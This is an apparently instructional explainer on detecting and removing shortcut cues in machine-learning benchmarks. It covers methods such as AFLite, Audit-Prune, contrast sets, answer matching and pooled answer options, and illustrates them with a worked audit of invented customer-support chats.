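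Any edit can change a model's output, so it helps to compare the test edit with a harmless edit of the same kind. Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks typical of human ones, without changing the words. As a control, they gave the same abstracts line breaks typical of machine-written text. On the three sets with the formatting cue, the human line breaks reversed 42% to 58% more of one public detector's correct decisions than the control did. These figures cover only the machine-written abstracts that the detector had recognized, which were fewer than half. Another detector, RADAR, gave almost the same average scores under both edits.

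*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole process. A language model suggests surface patterns and writes each one as a short program, such as a check for the word "never". The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then has a language model remove each pattern from the text while preserving the right answer, and measures how the classifier's prediction changes. BERT relied on 9 of the 10 patterns found in MNLI, and RoBERTa on 6. Both models had the same training data, so analyzing the dataset alone would not reveal this difference. The method's weak point is that language models both write the edits and judge whether the meaning has stayed the same.

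Edits can also change the right answer, as Srikanth and Rudinger's did. A collection of items edited this way is called a contrast set. *PragWorld* (2025) makes small changes to conversations, such as swapping names, adding a negation or changing a quantity. In one of its dialogues, Alice asks whether Jack put the limes in the bedroom and Bob says yes. If Bob said no instead, a model that followed the conversation would change its answer.

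Large language models need one more correction. When an edit makes an item hard to understand, a model may fall back on a favorite answer. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items without their nouns. The share of its performance that survived was:

R = 100 × (score after the edit − guessing) / (original score − guessing)

R was 22% on the raw answers and 49% after the researchers subtracted each answer's average score to cancel the model's preference for certain answers. The raw figure would have greatly overstated how much the model depended on nouns.

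### A small audit with invented numbers

Suppose a company has 1,000 test chats between customers and support agents. The task is to decide whether the agent solved the customer's problem. A neural model gets 840 right. The duplicate check finds that 80 of the test chats are near-copies of training chats. The model gets 76 of these right, so its accuracy on the other 920 is 764/920 = 83.0%. The agent solved the problem in half of those 920 chats.

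An approximate 95% confidence interval for an accuracy p on n items is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the neural model, this is 83.0% ± 2.4 points. The company then runs the ladder:

| System | Correct out of 920 | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 460 | 50.0 | – |
| Length and formatting | 515 | 56.0 | 52.8–59.2 |
| Overlap of the customer's first and last messages | 534 | 58.0 | 54.9–61.2 |
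| Forest on six features | 672 | 73.0 | 70.2–75.9 |
| TF-IDF, whole chat | 690 | 75.0 | 72.2–77.8 |
| TF-IDF, agent's words only | 699 | 76.0 | 73.2–78.7 |
| Neural model | 764 | 83.0 | 80.6–85.5 |

The intervals are calculated as if each item came from a different chat. If the 920 items came from 230 chats with four items each, and the errors within a chat had a correlation of 0.2, the intervals would need to be √(1 + 3 × 0.2) = 1.26 times as wide. In that case, it is better to resample whole chats, as Amini and colleagues did. The evaluator draws chats at random, with repeats allowed, and computes the score, then does this again about 2,000 times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the scores.

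Length is weakly informative, perhaps because unsolved problems lead to longer chats, which would be a valid cue. The suspicious result is that the agent's words do as well as the whole chat. The neural model still has a real lead. It gets 125 chats right that the agent-only baseline gets wrong, and the reverse happens on 60. Its lead is (125 − 60)/920 = 7.1 points, with an interval of:

7.1 ± 100 × 1.96 × √(125 + 60 − 65²/920) / 920 = 4.2 to 9.9 points

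The phrase with the highest weight in the agent-only baseline is "Glad I could help". It occurs in 225 solved chats and 25 unsolved ones. A program that labels a chat as solved only if it contains this phrase gets 225 solved and 435 unsolved chats right, for a total of 660, or 71.7%.

The company also runs the Test-set Stress-Test on the agent's words. Before training, a language model gives the right label an average probability of 0.55. Training raises this to 0.73 with random folds, but only to 0.69 when each agent's chats all stay in the same fold, so some of the gain with random folds came from recognizing individual agents. Most of the chats with the highest bias scores contain the phrase.

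The company tests whether the neural model uses the phrase by comparing the model's accuracy on solved and unsolved chats that contain it. The model gets 218 of the 225 solved chats right (96.9%) and 10 of the 25 unsolved ones (40%). The gap is 57 points, with an interval of roughly 38 to 76. The interval is wide because only 25 chats break the pattern. Those chats may also be harder for other reasons.

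The company gets more precise evidence by deleting the phrase from the 218 solved chats that the model got right. People confirm that the problem still looks solved in the edited chats. The model's prediction changes in 61 of them. Deleting a different short sentence by the agent instead changes the prediction in 9 chats, 4 of which are among the 61. The difference is 24 percentage points, with an interval of 18 to 30, so the phrase decides the model's answer in roughly a quarter of these chats. In the others, the rest of the conversation is enough for the model to reach the same answer.

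## How to remove shortcuts and report what remains

The company in the example now knows that "Glad I could help" predicts the label and that its model relies on the phrase. It could delete chats until the phrase no longer predicts the label, or write new chats that don't follow the pattern.

| Version | Phrase, solved | Phrase, unsolved | No phrase, solved | No phrase, unsolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
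| Original | 225 | 25 | 235 | 435 | 920 |
| Pruned | 25 | 25 | 235 | 235 | 520 |
| Rewritten | 225 | 225 | 435 | 435 | 1,320 |

In both repaired versions, half of the chats are solved, whether or not they contain the phrase. Pruning takes minutes but discards 400 chats and leaves only 50 that contain the phrase. Rewriting keeps every chat, but people have to write and check 400 new ones.

A real benchmark usually contains many cues, and nobody has a full list of them. Several algorithms therefore look for predictable items instead of specific phrases.

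### AFLite

AFLite (short for lightweight adversarial filtering) first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of commonsense reasoning. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to existing datasets. It works as follows:

1. Train a neural model on a small part of the data, set that part aside, and use the model to turn every other item into a list of numbers.
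2. Split the items at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the rest.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, as long as they are above a threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until few items pass the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

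RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92.6% to 62.6% after filtering. Filtering cut the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, but RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random subset of that smaller size. Lack of training data therefore explains only about 4 of the 30 points. Removing the same number of items in a single pass gave 72.1%, so filtering in repeated rounds lowers accuracy further.

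RoBERTa did learn shortcuts from some of the removed items. Le Bras and colleagues trained it on a more lightly filtered version and tested it on the HANS items that break the three faulty rules. Its accuracy rose from 88.4% to 94.1% on the word-overlap items and from 28.2% to 46.3% on the items about unbroken stretches of words. Training on a random subset of the same size gave only 56.6% and 19.6%.

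But AFLite's classifiers use the whole item, so they can't distinguish items with artifacts from items that are just easy. Human accuracy on SNLI also fell after filtering, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filter may remove genuinely easy items. The filter also left part of the known artifact in place, since a hypothesis-only RoBERTa still scored 48.5%, above the 33% expected from guessing.

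### Iterative Bias Pruning and the random-removal control

Iterative Bias Pruning, by Brown and colleagues, avoids part of this problem by withholding the image or video from the classifier. It starts with the bias scores from the Test-set Stress-Test, then repeatedly removes a batch of the highest-scoring questions and rescores the rest until it has removed a fixed number of questions or no score exceeds a threshold.

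The released version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, comes from hand-written filters instead. One filter removes a question about an object's size if the answer is close to the average for that kind of object. The filters removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, or 54%. The table gives the scores of the video model trained on 10,000 questions from the same templates.

| Questions kept | Without video | With video | Gap |
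|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,130 | 44.7 | 57.1 | 12.4 |
| 2,362, hand-written filters | 32.0 | 48.7 | 16.7 |
| About 2,360, Iterative Bias Pruning | – | – | 14.1–14.7 |
| 2,362, chosen at random | – | – | 12.4 |

The last row shows the results of removing the same number of items at random. Any smaller test set gives somewhat different scores by chance, so a developer has to compare the filter with random removal. On VSI-Bench, random removal left the average gap unchanged, so the wider gap after filtering must come from which questions the filter removed.

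The control matters even more when the effect is small. Brown and colleagues also removed 100 questions from MMMU, and another model's gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. This small improvement could be due to chance, because the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points in 1,000 random removals of the same size.

The filters also changed the mix of questions. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Easy questions made up 22% of the direction questions before filtering and 55% afterward, so a model could score higher on direction just because more of the questions were easy. Brown and colleagues therefore advise against treating the new set as a direct replacement for the original. A developer can reduce the problem by reporting each type separately or by weighting the types as in the original set.

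They did not rerun the stress test on the pruned questions, so new patterns may have appeared. The choice of classifier also matters a lot. When they removed questions automatically with a language model and with a random forest, the two lists shared only 68 questions out of 1,132.

### Audit-Prune and TruthfulQA-476

Audit-Prune, by Namjoo and colleagues, targets named cues, in this case the six style features of a TruthfulQA answer. It scores each pair of answers by how strongly the pair supports the pattern that the logistic regression has learned:

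b = Σ |β_f| × |d_f|, counting only features where d_f and D_f have the same sign

Here β_f is the classifier's weight for feature f, and d_f is the true answer's value for that feature minus the false answer's, in standard deviations. D_f is the average of d_f over all pairs.

Suppose true answers in a dataset tend to be longer and contain more negations, with weights of 0.3 for length and 0.8 for negations. In one pair, the true answer is 1.5 standard deviations higher on negations but 0.5 lower on length. Only the negations follow the pattern, so b = 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. In another pair, the true answer is 1 standard deviation longer but the false answer has more negations, so b = 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Audit-Prune would remove the first pair before the second.

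After each removal, the program refits the classifier. Once the AUC reaches the target, the program restores any removed pairs that don't push the AUC back above it. With a target of 0.53, it removed 403 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs and then restored 89, which left 476. The AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528, and accuracy fell from 68.9% to 52.2%. The remaining pairs still contain negations, but these no longer help much in predicting which answer is true.

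AFLite left an AUC of 0.603 at the same size. This comparison favors Audit-Prune, which minimizes the very measure used to judge it.

Model rankings differed slightly between the pruned and full versions, with a rank correlation of 0.915 across 14 open-weight models (1 means an identical order). Random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them scored below 0.915, so chance could have produced the change. The models range from a small version of GPT-2 to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A high correlation is easy to get when abilities differ this much, and it doesn't show whether two similar models would keep their order.

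Pruning also changed the mix of topics. TruthfulQA-476 retains only 6 of 22 pairs about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics, but 14 of 16 about misquotations. The pruned version is better for testing whether a classifier has learned style, but it covers fewer of the misconceptions, such as superstitions, that TruthfulQA is meant to test.

### The case against filtering

A filter may remove only the items that one model finds easy. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested this on 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the four options without the question, in eight random orders. The filter removed a question if Haiku chose the right option at least five times. It kept 8,128 questions, on which Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected from guessing.

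GPT-5.6, which was not used for the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same questions under the same conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0%. The exam had been public since 2024, but Ovcharov found no evidence that memorization explained these results.

Some other models seemed to beat chance only because they favored one position. To correct for this, Ovcharov calculated what each model's habit alone would earn:

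expected score = Σ (share of the model's answers in position j × share of right answers in position j)

Llama 3.1 8B chose option A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions. Choosing letters at random at the same rates as Llama would score 28.7%, which accounts for almost all of its actual score of 29.2%. Subtracting the equivalent baseline from GPT-5.6's score leaves 26.5 points that its letter preferences can't explain.

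Part of GPT-5.6's success may come from legal knowledge. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "minor everyday transactions", a phrase from the civil code, and a wrong one is "various everyday transactions". Recognizing the phrase requires some legal knowledge, but it doesn't show that a model can apply the law.

A filter that works against one baseline method can also fail against another. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, cleaned to make it harder to answer from the options alone. The cleaning lowered the accuracy of a model prompted with only the options. But when Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on the options without the questions, it reached 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on the original HellaSwag.

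Filtering can also make comparisons between models unfair. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied AFLite to four test sets with 18 filtering models. The tested models' ranking depended on the choice of filter, and nearly all of them ranked lower when the filter used the same pretrained model as they did. Stronger filters also left more items on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of these items may be hard, but others are probably ambiguous or mislabeled.

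A more basic objection to filtering, in line with Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument, is that it can remove ordinary language, such as the "no" used to deny a myth. Without such language, the test would no longer resemble the conversations it is meant to represent.

These objections have reasonable replies. Haiku's filter did find real weaknesses, since eleven of twelve other models scored between 52% and 79% on a sample of the rejected questions without seeing the questions. Phang and colleagues point out that rankings become noisier anyway when only hard items remain and scores converge. On MNLI, the strongest filter left every model below 45%, so a few items could change the order. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several filtering models, though this would not resolve disputed labels.

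Filtering is therefore more useful for making a second test set than for replacing the first. The developer can keep the original set, with its ordinary language, and use the filtered set to see how much of a score depends on the predictable items. Any description of a set as "filtered" should name the model and method used, and the check should be repeated when a stronger model becomes available.

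### Rewriting items

A contrast set consists of items edited slightly so that the right answer changes. Adding such edits to the training data as well is usually called counterfactual augmentation. In the support chats, an editor could change the customer's last message from "It works now" to "It still doesn't work" but keep "Glad I could help", so that phrase would no longer indicate the right label.

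The main drawback of editing items is the checking, because every edit needs a new label, whereas pruning keeps items whose labels people have already verified. For their 131 pairs with reversed styles, Namjoo and colleagues had one language model write the answers and another check them, then verified every pair by hand. Edits take much less work when a program can make them without affecting the right answer, as with the shuffled histories in ShARC-Mod.

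An edit can also reverse a cue instead of removing it. On the reversed TruthfulQA pairs, a program that did the opposite of the six-feature classifier would get every answer right. Such a set is useful for finding models that rely on style, but it would be a poor replacement for TruthfulQA. Ovcharov had a milder version of this problem. After the wrong options in the exam questions were rewritten, the model's score without the question fell to 16.8%. A program that avoided the model's choice and picked among the other three options would score (100 − 16.8)/3 = 27.7%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

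The rewritten chats in the first table have a less obvious flaw. All 200 new chats with the phrase are unsolved, and all 200 without it are solved. If the editors' style is recognizable, a model can get all 400 right by combining two cues, the style and the phrase. Neither cue alone predicts the label, much as with the code words in Feng and colleagues' experiment. To prevent this, the editors should also rewrite some chats without changing the labels, so that the editors' style appears with both labels whether or not a chat contains the phrase.

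Sometimes a developer can delete the cue from every item. Watson and colleagues, whose 2026 study Ovcharov describes, removed outcome-revealing language from 33,158 British employment tribunal claims. Prediction accuracy barely fell, so the texts contained other useful evidence. The company could likewise delete "Glad I could help" from all 250 chats that contain it. Deleting the phrase keeps every chat and needs few new checks, but it leaves any similar phrase that the audit missed.

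### Free answers matched to a reference

A system can't use cues in the answer options if it never sees the options. In answer matching, the system writes its own answer, and a second language model checks whether that answer means the same as the reference answer.

Chandak and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems for which a program could check the answers. They measured each method's agreement with the program on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Multiple choice reached only 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve without the options. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it, so comparing two answers seems much easier than judging one.

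The format also changed the model rankings. With free answers, several open-weight models fell and some chat models rose. Accuracy on the science test GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points across models. Evaluating 17 models with free answers cost no more than with multiple choice, because the models wrote longer responses when given options.

Converting an existing benchmark is harder. Many questions make sense only with their options, as in "Which of these is true?", and others have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues removed both kinds and had fewer than half of the questions left, with a larger share from science and mathematics than before. DREAM would probably be hard to convert too, since a question like why a mother won't give her son food can be answered in many ways.

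The matcher can make mistakes too, just as LoCoMo's usual grader often accepted wrong answers that were on topic. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a system could fool their matchers by giving vague answers or several answers at once. A developer should therefore test the matcher on deliberately wrong answers before trusting its scores.

Replacing multiple-choice questions with free-form ones does not remove cues in the question itself. On the VSI-Bench questions that ask for a number without giving options, training on the other folds raised the language model's score without the video from 24.0 to 46.0, a larger gain than on the multiple-choice questions. Developers of a dialogue benchmark with free-form answers therefore still have to test whether a model can answer without the conversation.

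### Pooled answer options

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) keep the answer options but make them harder to eliminate. They combine the options from several questions about the same passage, image or video into one list, and ask the model to match each question with an answer. This method doesn't require anyone to write new questions or grade free-form answers.

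With N questions and M options in the pool, the chance of guessing every answer is:

(M − N)! / M!

For five questions with four options each, this is about 1 in 1.9 million. With five separate multiple-choice questions, it is 1 in 1,024.

They tested 18 models on eight benchmarks, and every model they tested on a benchmark did worse with pooled options. They call the loss the elimination credit, because multiple choice had rewarded the model for ruling out the few options written for each question. These are some of the results on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages:

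| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Pooled (%) | Elimination credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 | 92.3 | 3.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6 | 56.2 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1 | 58.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 46.7 | 23.7 |

The second and third models swapped ranks. To test whether the longer prompt had caused the losses, Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with right answers to unrelated questions. Five models averaged 84.2% with these pools, compared with 59.6% with the normal pools and 75.8% with multiple choice, so the length of the list did not cause the losses.

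Pooling can create ambiguous items when an option written for one question also answers another. Three language models checked for this and flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions. Leaving out the affected groups raised the share of groups that Gemini 3.6 Flash got completely right from 52.0% to 56.2%, so ambiguity accounts for part of the loss.

The same pools can test whether a model declines to answer when the right answer is missing. When the researchers deleted two of the five right answers, seven of eight open-weight models still answered at least 87% of the affected questions. The researchers also report how often a model declines a question that has an answer, and a program that always declined would fail on that measure.

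But pooling doesn't make a benchmark depend more on its context. When the passage was removed from RACE, a set of reading exams, models lost 43% of their accuracy with multiple choice and 37% with pooled options. Pooling also requires several questions per context, and DREAM averages only 1.6 per dialogue.

### What to report

Every remedy leaves some shortcuts in place, so the results should let a reader judge how much they matter. A benchmark's results table should include:

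- the whole ladder of baselines, on the same items and with the same metric as the neural models
- each model's margin over the best surface baseline, with a confidence interval
- more than one metric, including accuracy within each class
- separate scores for the items that the best surface baseline gets right and wrong

If the developer has pruned the data, the report should also name the filtering model, give the result of removing items at random, and state how many items of each type remain. Phang and colleagues advise testing many models and not judging the new set's difficulty by the filtering model's performance.

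The next table applies these rules to the 920 original support chats. Model A is the neural model from the audit, and model B is a new competitor. The best surface baseline is the TF-IDF classifier that uses only the agent's words. The table omits the middle of the ladder, which appears in the audit above.

| System | All chats (%) | Solved (%) | Unsolved (%) | Margin in points (95% interval) | Baseline right, 699 chats (%) | Baseline wrong, 221 chats (%) |
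|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "solved" | 50.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | −26.0 | 50.4 | 48.9 |
| TF-IDF, agent's words | 76.0 | 76.5 | 75.4 | – | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Model A | 83.0 | 87.0 | 79.1 | 7.1 (4.2–9.9) | 91.4 | 56.6 |
| Model B | 81.5 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 5.5 (2.1–9.0) | 85.1 | 70.1 |

The company would choose model A on total accuracy alone, but that model's lead of 14 chats could easily be chance. On the 221 chats that the baseline gets wrong, model B leads by 30 chats, or 13.6 points. Even if we treat the two results as independent samples, the interval for that lead is about 5 to 22 points.

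Model B seems to rely less on the agent's wording. It is also better at recognizing unsolved problems, which matters if the company wants to contact customers who still need help. Model B is probably the safer choice if the agents get a new script next month and stop writing "Glad I could help", but the two models may do about equally well if the chats stay the same.

The 221 chats in the last column are the baseline's failures, so they will contain more than their share of mislabeled chats. Suppose 20 of them have the wrong label. A model that judged every chat correctly would then score only 201/221 = 91% on this group. The company should have people label these chats again, without seeing the first label, and report human accuracy next to the models' scores.
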